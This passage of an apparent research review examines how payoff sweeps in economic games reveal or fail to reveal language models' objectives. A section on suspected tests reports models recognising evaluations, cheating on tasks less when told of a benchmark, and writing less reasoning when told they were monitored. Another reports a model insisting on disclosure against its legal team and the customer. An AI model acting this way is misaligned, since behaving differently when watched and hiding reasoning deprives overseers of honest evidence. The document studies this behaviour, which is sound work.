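| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 56.9% | 60.4% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 8.8% | 7.4% |

GPT-4's low, flat rates match those of a selfish agent with occasional lapses. The order of the games could easily explain why the other two models seem to have become more generous as the stakes grew. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 75 to 85 per cent of the time in the first game and 20 to 30 per cent in the third, whatever the stake. The experiment used four orders. The 100-yen game came first in two and third in the other two, while the 400-yen game came first once, second twice and third once.

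Suppose a model ignores the stakes and gives 80 per cent of the time in the first game, 75 per cent in the second and 25 per cent in the third. If the four orders are equally common, it gives 52.5 per cent of the time at 100 yen and about 64 per cent at 400. Those figures almost match GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Using all six possible orders would have given each stake the same average position and removed this trend.

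### What people do when the stakes rise

People in other experiments didn't always respond to stakes as the students did. Polachek and colleagues describe a 1968 study of 216 people who defected more often at higher stakes. They also cite mixed evidence from television game shows with large prizes. Stakes had no important effect in the American show *Friend or Foe?*, but contestants in the British show *Golden Balls* cooperated less when more money was at stake.

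*Incentive Magnitude Effects in Experimental Games* (2018) reports a direct test of scaling with 94 people at the University of Leicester. Half played 12 games with payoffs of up to £5, and half played the same games with every payoff five times as large. One randomly chosen game determined each person's pay. The two groups' choices didn't differ significantly in any game, but with about 47 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of 10 or 15 percentage points. None of the games was a prisoner's dilemma.

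Han and colleagues draw on a wider set of human studies to argue that models are not simply copying people. People's contributions to a shared pool hardly change with the stakes, and people dividing a sum of money give away a slightly smaller share when the sum is larger. Within a given game, people also tend to respond in the same direction, mainly when the stakes are large relative to their income. The models responded in different directions, mostly at stakes that a person would consider trivial.

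#### Three dollars or 300 cents

People do sometimes respond to the numbers themselves. *Cognitive Constraints on How Economic Rewards Affect Cooperation* describes two experiments that separated the numbers in a prisoner's dilemma from their monetary value. In the first, changing a reward from $3 to 300 cents increased cooperation. In the second, raising it from 3 cents to 300 cents increased cooperation, but raising it from 3 cents to $3 did not. The logarithm of the printed number predicted 97 per cent of the variation in cooperation, while the monetary value predicted none.

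One possible reason is that people compare numbers on a compressed mental scale. The logarithm of 3 is 68 per cent of the logarithm of 5, but the logarithm of 300 is 92 per cent of the logarithm of 500. A reward of 300 for cooperating may therefore seem closer to a temptation of 500 than 3 seems to 5. This explanation works only if people compare the ratio of the logarithms, because the difference between them is the same in both cases.

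The result resembles that of GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok, which also cooperated more when given larger numbers. But the students in the yen experiment saw larger numbers too, and they became less cooperative. Human behaviour therefore doesn't give a single pattern that a model could have learned to imitate.

### Changing the value without changing the numbers

Lu and colleagues instead left the points in GPT-4o's payoff table alone and raised the stated value of each point from $0.50 to $50, and then to $5,000. GPT-4o's results stayed the same. It had become more selfish when Huynh and colleagues made the printed payoffs smaller, so it may respond more to the numbers in the table than to their dollar value. But the two experiments used different games and prompts, and GPT-4o already cooperated with cooperators almost all the time in Lu's experiment, so its cooperation had little room to increase.

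A threshold or a fixed penalty would predict a decrease in cooperation, and there was plenty of room for one. With T = 90, R = 45 and S = 10, defecting on a cooperator earns the second mover 45 extra points and adds 10 to the pair's total. These gains are worth $22.50 and $5 at $0.50 a point, and $225,000 and $50,000 at $5,000 a point. If GPT-4o had treated these sums as real money, its continued cooperation would imply a threshold above $50,000 or a penalty above $225,000. It seems more likely that the imaginary dollars had little effect on its choices. A penalty measured in points would also fit the result, because the number of points never changed.

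An experimenter could distinguish between these possibilities by adapting the dollars-and-cents experiment for a second mover who has seen the other player cooperate. The table starts from T = 8, R = 3 and S = 0, so the pair earns more in total if the second mover defects. It assumes a threshold of $50.

| Printed T, R, S | Value of a point | Pair's gain from defecting | Threshold agent |
|---|---|---|---|
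| 8, 3, 0 | $1 | $2 | Cooperates |
| 800, 300, 0 | 1 cent | $2 | Cooperates |
| 8, 3, 0 | $100 | $200 | Defects |
| 800, 300, 0 | $1 | $200 | Defects |

A model that responds only to the printed numbers would make the same choice in the first and third versions, and might make a different one in the second and fourth. An agent with a fixed penalty of $50 would make the same choices as the threshold agent here. Repeating the test with T = 4 would distinguish these two agents, because only the fixed-penalty agent would then defect at $100 a point.

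## Results that look like an objective but are not

A change of scale can alter a model's choices for reasons unrelated to the candidate objectives. A sweep can also produce the flat line or clean switch that an objective predicts even if the model does not have that objective. The data usually contain some sign that a result is misleading, and a quick extra test identifies most such results.

### Flat responses

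If a second mover has seen cooperation and makes the same choice at every T, there are at least five possible explanations.

| Explanation | Sign in the data | Check |
|---|---|---|
| It follows a strict rule | It always cooperates, whatever the label or position | Use an allocation table, where nobody has cooperated and the rule doesn't apply; the payoffs may now affect its choice |
| It is selfish and every game is a dilemma | It always defects | Set T below R; it should cooperate |
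| The grid is too narrow | It always cooperates, and the highest T is below some candidate's switching point | Raise T further |
| It prefers one label or position | It always picks that label or position | Swap the labels and the order |
| It ignores the numbers | No payoff changes its choice, in this game or any other | Offer an allocation table in which one option gives both players more |

The last check needs a setting where no rule applies, because a firm rule can also make a model refuse an option that everyone prefers. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) describes a case in which a customer asks a financial company's AI agent about its data policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 insisted on disclosing the details even after the legal team warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer said they would rather read the policy online.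 The model understood the question but wouldn't make an exception.

### The order of the options

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models in August 2026 with a set of games called SILICA. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-14B cooperated in 85 per cent of rounds. Listing the two actions in the opposite order, with the same words and payoffs, lowered its cooperation by 58 percentage points. The same change lowered cooperation by 40 points in Llama 3.1.

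Rearranging the same information, for example by swapping the actions or laying out a persona as a table, significantly changed behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing the content, for example with a selfish persona or a moral framing, did so in 56 of 111. Large order effects therefore seem uncommon, but an experimenter cannot know in advance which models have them.

An order effect as large as Qwen3-14B's could easily change the conclusion of a sweep. A fall from 85 to 27 per cent divides the odds of cooperating by about 15. Suppose a utilitarian second mover with T* = 6 and a slope of k = 4 had a position preference of this size at every T. Its apparent switching point would be about 4.3 in one order and 8.4 in the other. With R = 3 and S = 0, someone who used only the first order might infer a weight of 0.4 on the other player's points, while someone who used only the second might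 infer a threshold of 2.4 points. The geometric mean of the two switching points is 6, the correct value. Pooling the answers from both orders also puts the midpoint at 6, but it makes the model look noisier than it is.

### Remembered thresholds

A model may switch choices at a value that was common in its training text instead of calculating the switching point from the payoffs. Bin Tareaf tested for this with an ultimatum game over 100 points. Rejection normally leaves both players with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third of the total. In an altered version, a responder who rejected the offer got 40 points. A responder who wants the most points should reject every offer below 40, while one who repeats the human threshold should accept an offer of 33 or 37.

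At first, copies of the same model made the offers, and seven of nine models never received an offer between 30 and 40 points. Bin Tareaf therefore gave the responders fixed offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points, with and without the guaranteed 40. The table shows how the guarantee affected the twelve models' thresholds.

| Threshold when rejection paid 40 points | Models |
|---|---|
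| Where the incentive put it | 1 |
| Moved part of the way | 2 |
| Moved the wrong way | 2 |
| Did not move | 3 |
| Appeared for the first time, at the human value | 1 |
| No threshold in either version | 3 |

The successful model, R1-Distill, was the only one of the twelve trained specifically to reason. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95 per cent of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-14B raised its threshold from 25 to 33, while Qwen2.5-14B lowered its from 33 to 10. Counting only one success may be slightly harsh. Bin Tareaf puts Qwen2.5-7B, whose threshold rose from 33 to 40, among the models that moved part of the way. If that means it still rejected offers of 40, it lost no payoff by doing so.

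All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and R1-Distill completed only part of the programme. The results are good evidence that a threshold can be unrelated to the incentive, but weak evidence of how often this happens in the largest models.

#### Was the human threshold a memory?

Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the ordinary game. When rejecting an offer earned 40 points, it rejected offers of 10 to 30 but accepted offers of 33 and 37, which left it 7 and 3 points worse off than rejecting them. Bin Tareaf calls this the clearest case of a memorised boundary.

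A slight concern for the proposer would explain the same choices. Suppose the responder gives the proposer's points a weight α, and the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection. The responder accepts an offer x when

x + α(100 − x) ≥ 40.

Rejecting 30 and accepting 33 fits any weight α between about 0.10 and 0.14. A responder with α in this range would accept every offer in the ordinary game, which fits Qwen3-32B's lack of a threshold there. A model that had memorised the human threshold should have used it in the ordinary game too.

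Changing the guaranteed amount would distinguish the explanations. The table gives the lowest offer that each kind of responder would accept.

| Guaranteed on rejection | Selfish | Weight of 0.12 on the proposer | Memorised threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 9 | About 33 |
| 40 | 40 | 32 | About 33 |
| 60 | 60 | 55 | About 33 |

The models without a threshold raise a similar problem. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when rejecting would have given it 40. Bin Tareaf treats this as a failure to respond to the situation, which may well be right, but a utilitarian would also accept every offer, because accepting gives the pair 100 points and rejecting gives them 40. Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma and gave its whole endowment in the first and last rounds of a public goods game, and both choices also maximise the joint total.

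Guaranteeing 120 points on rejection would distinguish a utilitarian model, which should then reject every offer, from one that ignores the payoffs, which should keep accepting. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step cut its cooperation by 99 percentage points, which is some evidence against a firm utilitarian objective.

#### A last round with no reason to defect

Models may also reproduce a learned pattern of when people defect. In another SILICA game, cooperating gave a higher payoff in every round, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds, but it defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. Three of the ten models tested showed some final-round defection of this kind.

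Pal and colleagues observed GPT-5 defecting in the last of ten rounds. It could have been following a plan to earn more points or repeating a remembered pattern. Changing the payoffs so that cooperation earns more points in the last round would help tell these explanations apart. Asking a model whether it recognises the game is not a good substitute, because recognition didn't predict behaviour in any of the SILICA games.

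#### The usual human answer

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave twelve models a choice list of eight questions about waiting for money. Each question offered either 20 cents in four weeks or a sum in one week that fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 in the last. Each model had to state the number of the first question where it would choose to wait.

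DeepSeek answered 7 when the earlier payment was 14 cents. When the researchers asked how it knew, it replied that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated a common human threshold. On another occasion it answered 5 and described both answers as plausible for a person. Qwen3 gave a similar explanation for answering 5 and then answered 4.

Both models gave these explanations after answering, so they are weak evidence of how the models reached their answers. In its explanation, DeepSeek also misstated the threshold as an increase of about 30 per cent, but going from 14 to 20 cents is an increase of 43 per cent.

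Asking a model where its choice changes also produces a switching point for every model that answers, even one whose separate choices would show none. Asking each question in a fresh session avoids this. If the questions must stay in one list, the experimenter could start the list at 17 cents, which moves the 14-cent payment from question 7 to question 4. A model that responds to the amounts should then switch three questions earlier, while one that repeats a typical answer may still answer 7.

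### Playing for points in a suspected test

A payoff table with two options looks like an exercise, and a model that treats it as one may not behave as it would in a real task. If it treats the table as a game theory problem, it may maximise its own points and switch sharply at T* = R, as a selfish agent would. It may instead treat the table as a test of character and cooperate throughout, which would look like rule-following.

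Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The test did not use payoff tables, so the rate in a payoff sweep could differ.

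Noticing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic looked for internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic published little about how much this awareness changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction.

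An experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests a way to measure the effect. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated by taking a shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice describes the work as tentative, but the difference between the two models is large.

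An experimenter could run a payoff sweep with and without a line telling the model that it is being tested. If the switching point, T*, moves, the model's belief about being tested probably affects its choices. If T* stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because a model that already suspects a test learns little from the line. The experimenter then needs to remove cues that suggest a test, for example by placing the same payoffs in a routine business task.

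Searching the answers for mentions of a test isn't enough to tell whether the model recognised one. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but said so in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

### Choices that fit more than one objective

Even if a model reads every payoff correctly, has no preference for a position and does not suspect it is being tested, its choices will still fit more than one objective. A well-chosen game can distinguish look-alikes such as inequality aversion and fixed penalties, but no finite set of games can distinguish every alternative.

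Suppose an agent defects only when it gains more than any one person loses. With one cooperator, this is the utilitarian's condition, T − R > R − S, so the two agents make the same choices in every two-player sweep of T, R, S and scale. They differ when defecting earns the agent 10 points and makes two cooperators lose 6 points each. The utilitarian cooperates because the total loss is 12, while the other agent defects because 10 is more than 6. An experimenter who had not thought of this alternative would not know to test for it, and would report that the agent is utilitarian.

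An agent could also maximise joint welfare only when a table lists the payoffs. No sweep of payoff tables could distinguish it from a utilitarian. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, raise the same problem about generosity. A model that shares money in a game may have learned a general pattern for social decisions, or it may be responding to cues in that game.

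#### From small games to realistic work

Libert and colleagues effectively ran a payoff sweep in three more realistic settings. In one, an AI technical support agent could recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who had already declined one because of the cost. The extra cost rose in five steps, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96 per cent of runs at the lowest step and 2 per cent at the highest. Most of the nine models recommended it less often as the cost rose, but Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large hardly changed, and GPT-5.4's recommendation rate went back up at the last step.

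In one of the other two settings, an agent had to decide whether to stop a chemical leak without legal approval, and in the other, whether to disclose details of a data policy. Libert and colleagues gave each model a score from 0 to 1 in each setting. The score combined consistency across paraphrases, a steady response to rising stakes, decisiveness, and choosing an option that everyone involved preferred. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data policy, and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.98 and 0.35.

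If a model can be consistent in one realistic task and inconsistent in another, a T* from a payoff table is weak evidence of what it will do in either. Abels and colleagues found a similar gap between simple choice tasks and strategic games.

### Is there a stable preference to find?

Some researchers treat a fitted preference as a useful summary. A weight or a switching point then only has to predict what the model will choose, not describe how the model works. Lu and colleagues interpret their fitted weights this way, and Abels and colleagues used fitted preferences to predict held-out choices. Others go further and treat an AI system as if it maximised a coherent utility function. Libert and colleagues cite 2025 work by Mazeika and others as an example.

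Sceptics doubt that switching points reflect a stable preference. Bin Tareaf argues that a threshold is evidence of a preference over outcomes only if it exists and moves with the incentive. One of the twelve SILICA models met this condition. Libert and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each dilemma without changing the numbers or the morally relevant facts. At one level of stakes, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an action differed by 99 percentage points between wordings. Eight of the nine models had a difference of more than 50 points in at least one case.

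Libert and colleagues offer two explanations for these differences and think their data fit both. The model may have a hidden policy that the wording obscures. Or it may have no hidden policy, because the output of a system that predicts the next word from the preceding text always depends on the wording.

The same data offer some support for the first explanation. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and setting, the average choice either moved fairly steadily in one direction as the stakes rose or stayed about the same, so wording doesn't remove all order from the choices. But the average could behave this way even if every answer depended on the wording.

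Testing many more wordings would help. If two of five paraphrases always lead to an action and three never do, the average is 40 per cent with a standard error of about 24 points, which is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. With a hundred wordings, an experimenter could fit T* on half of them, then use it to predict choices under the other half and in a different setting. Successful predictions would justify using T* as a summary, but they would not show that the model represents a preference internally. They also might not help someone predict what a deployed model will do with the one prompt it receives.

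### What stated reasoning adds

The reasons a model gives can suggest objectives to test. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models 640 dilemmas. In each one, a self-driving car cannot avoid a crash, and the model must choose which of two groups to save. Another model sorted the stated reasons into eight consequentialist types, such as saving the most lives, and eight deontological types, such as treating everyone equally.

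| | Reasons first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist share of reasons minus deontological share | 5 points | 23 points |
| Tendency to save the larger group (1 = always) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

When models gave their reasons before choosing, the reasons became more deontological while the choices became more utilitarian. Someone reading only the reasons would probably have expected the opposite shift in choices. One likely cause is that appeals to equality aren't always arguments against saving more people. Models that appealed more often to the equal value of every life also tended to save the larger group.

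Reasons given before a decision were more closely related to the models' choices than reasons given afterwards, so they are better evidence. But asking for them first also changes the choices the experimenter is trying to explain, so it is best to run the sweep both ways and estimate a separate T* for each.

A payoff sweep can test the reason a model gives for its choice. Suppose a model cooperates at T = 4, with R = 3 and S = 0, and explains that cooperating gives the higher joint total. At T = 9, defecting gives the higher joint total, so by that reasoning the model should defect. If it still cooperates and now cites loyalty, the joint total probably didn't determine its first choice.

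The lack of a stated calculation is weaker evidence. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. A model with that ability could easily compare 2R with T + S without mentioning either. The same report says OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

### What internal features add

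Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and see whether its choices change. Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B in the dictator game, where one player decides how much of 100 units to give to a stranger. The model gave away 49 per cent on average when the prompt called it generous and 22 per cent when the prompt called it selfish. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, to find the features that differed most between the two prompts.

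They then kept the generous prompt and replaced the values of some features with their values under the selfish prompt. Replacing 328 features that were relatively more active in multi-step reasoning tasks reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing 328 features chosen at random from the remaining candidates reduced it by 0.6 points. The difference is evidence, unavailable from behaviour alone, that the first group helps produce the choice.

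The effect extended to other games. Zhang and colleagues calculated the difference in feature activity between the generous and selfish prompts and added it while the model answered a neutral prompt. In the trust game, the average investment rose from 16.4 to 43.2 per cent of the endowment. Subtracting the difference lowered it to 2.8 per cent. Neither change had much effect on the answers to three numerical puzzles that involved no other person.

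It is less clear what these features represent. In the ultimatum game, pushing the model in the generous direction also raised the lowest offer it would accept. An agent that cared more about the joint total or the other player should accept lower offers, because rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. A preference for equal division fits this result better than altruism does.

Combining the two methods could narrow the possibilities. An experimenter could strengthen the same features in a second mover that has seen cooperation, and measure how far T* moves at several values of S. If the features add weight to the other player's payoff, T* should rise more when the cooperator has more to lose. If they add a fixed reluctance to break a rule, T* should rise by the same amount at every S.
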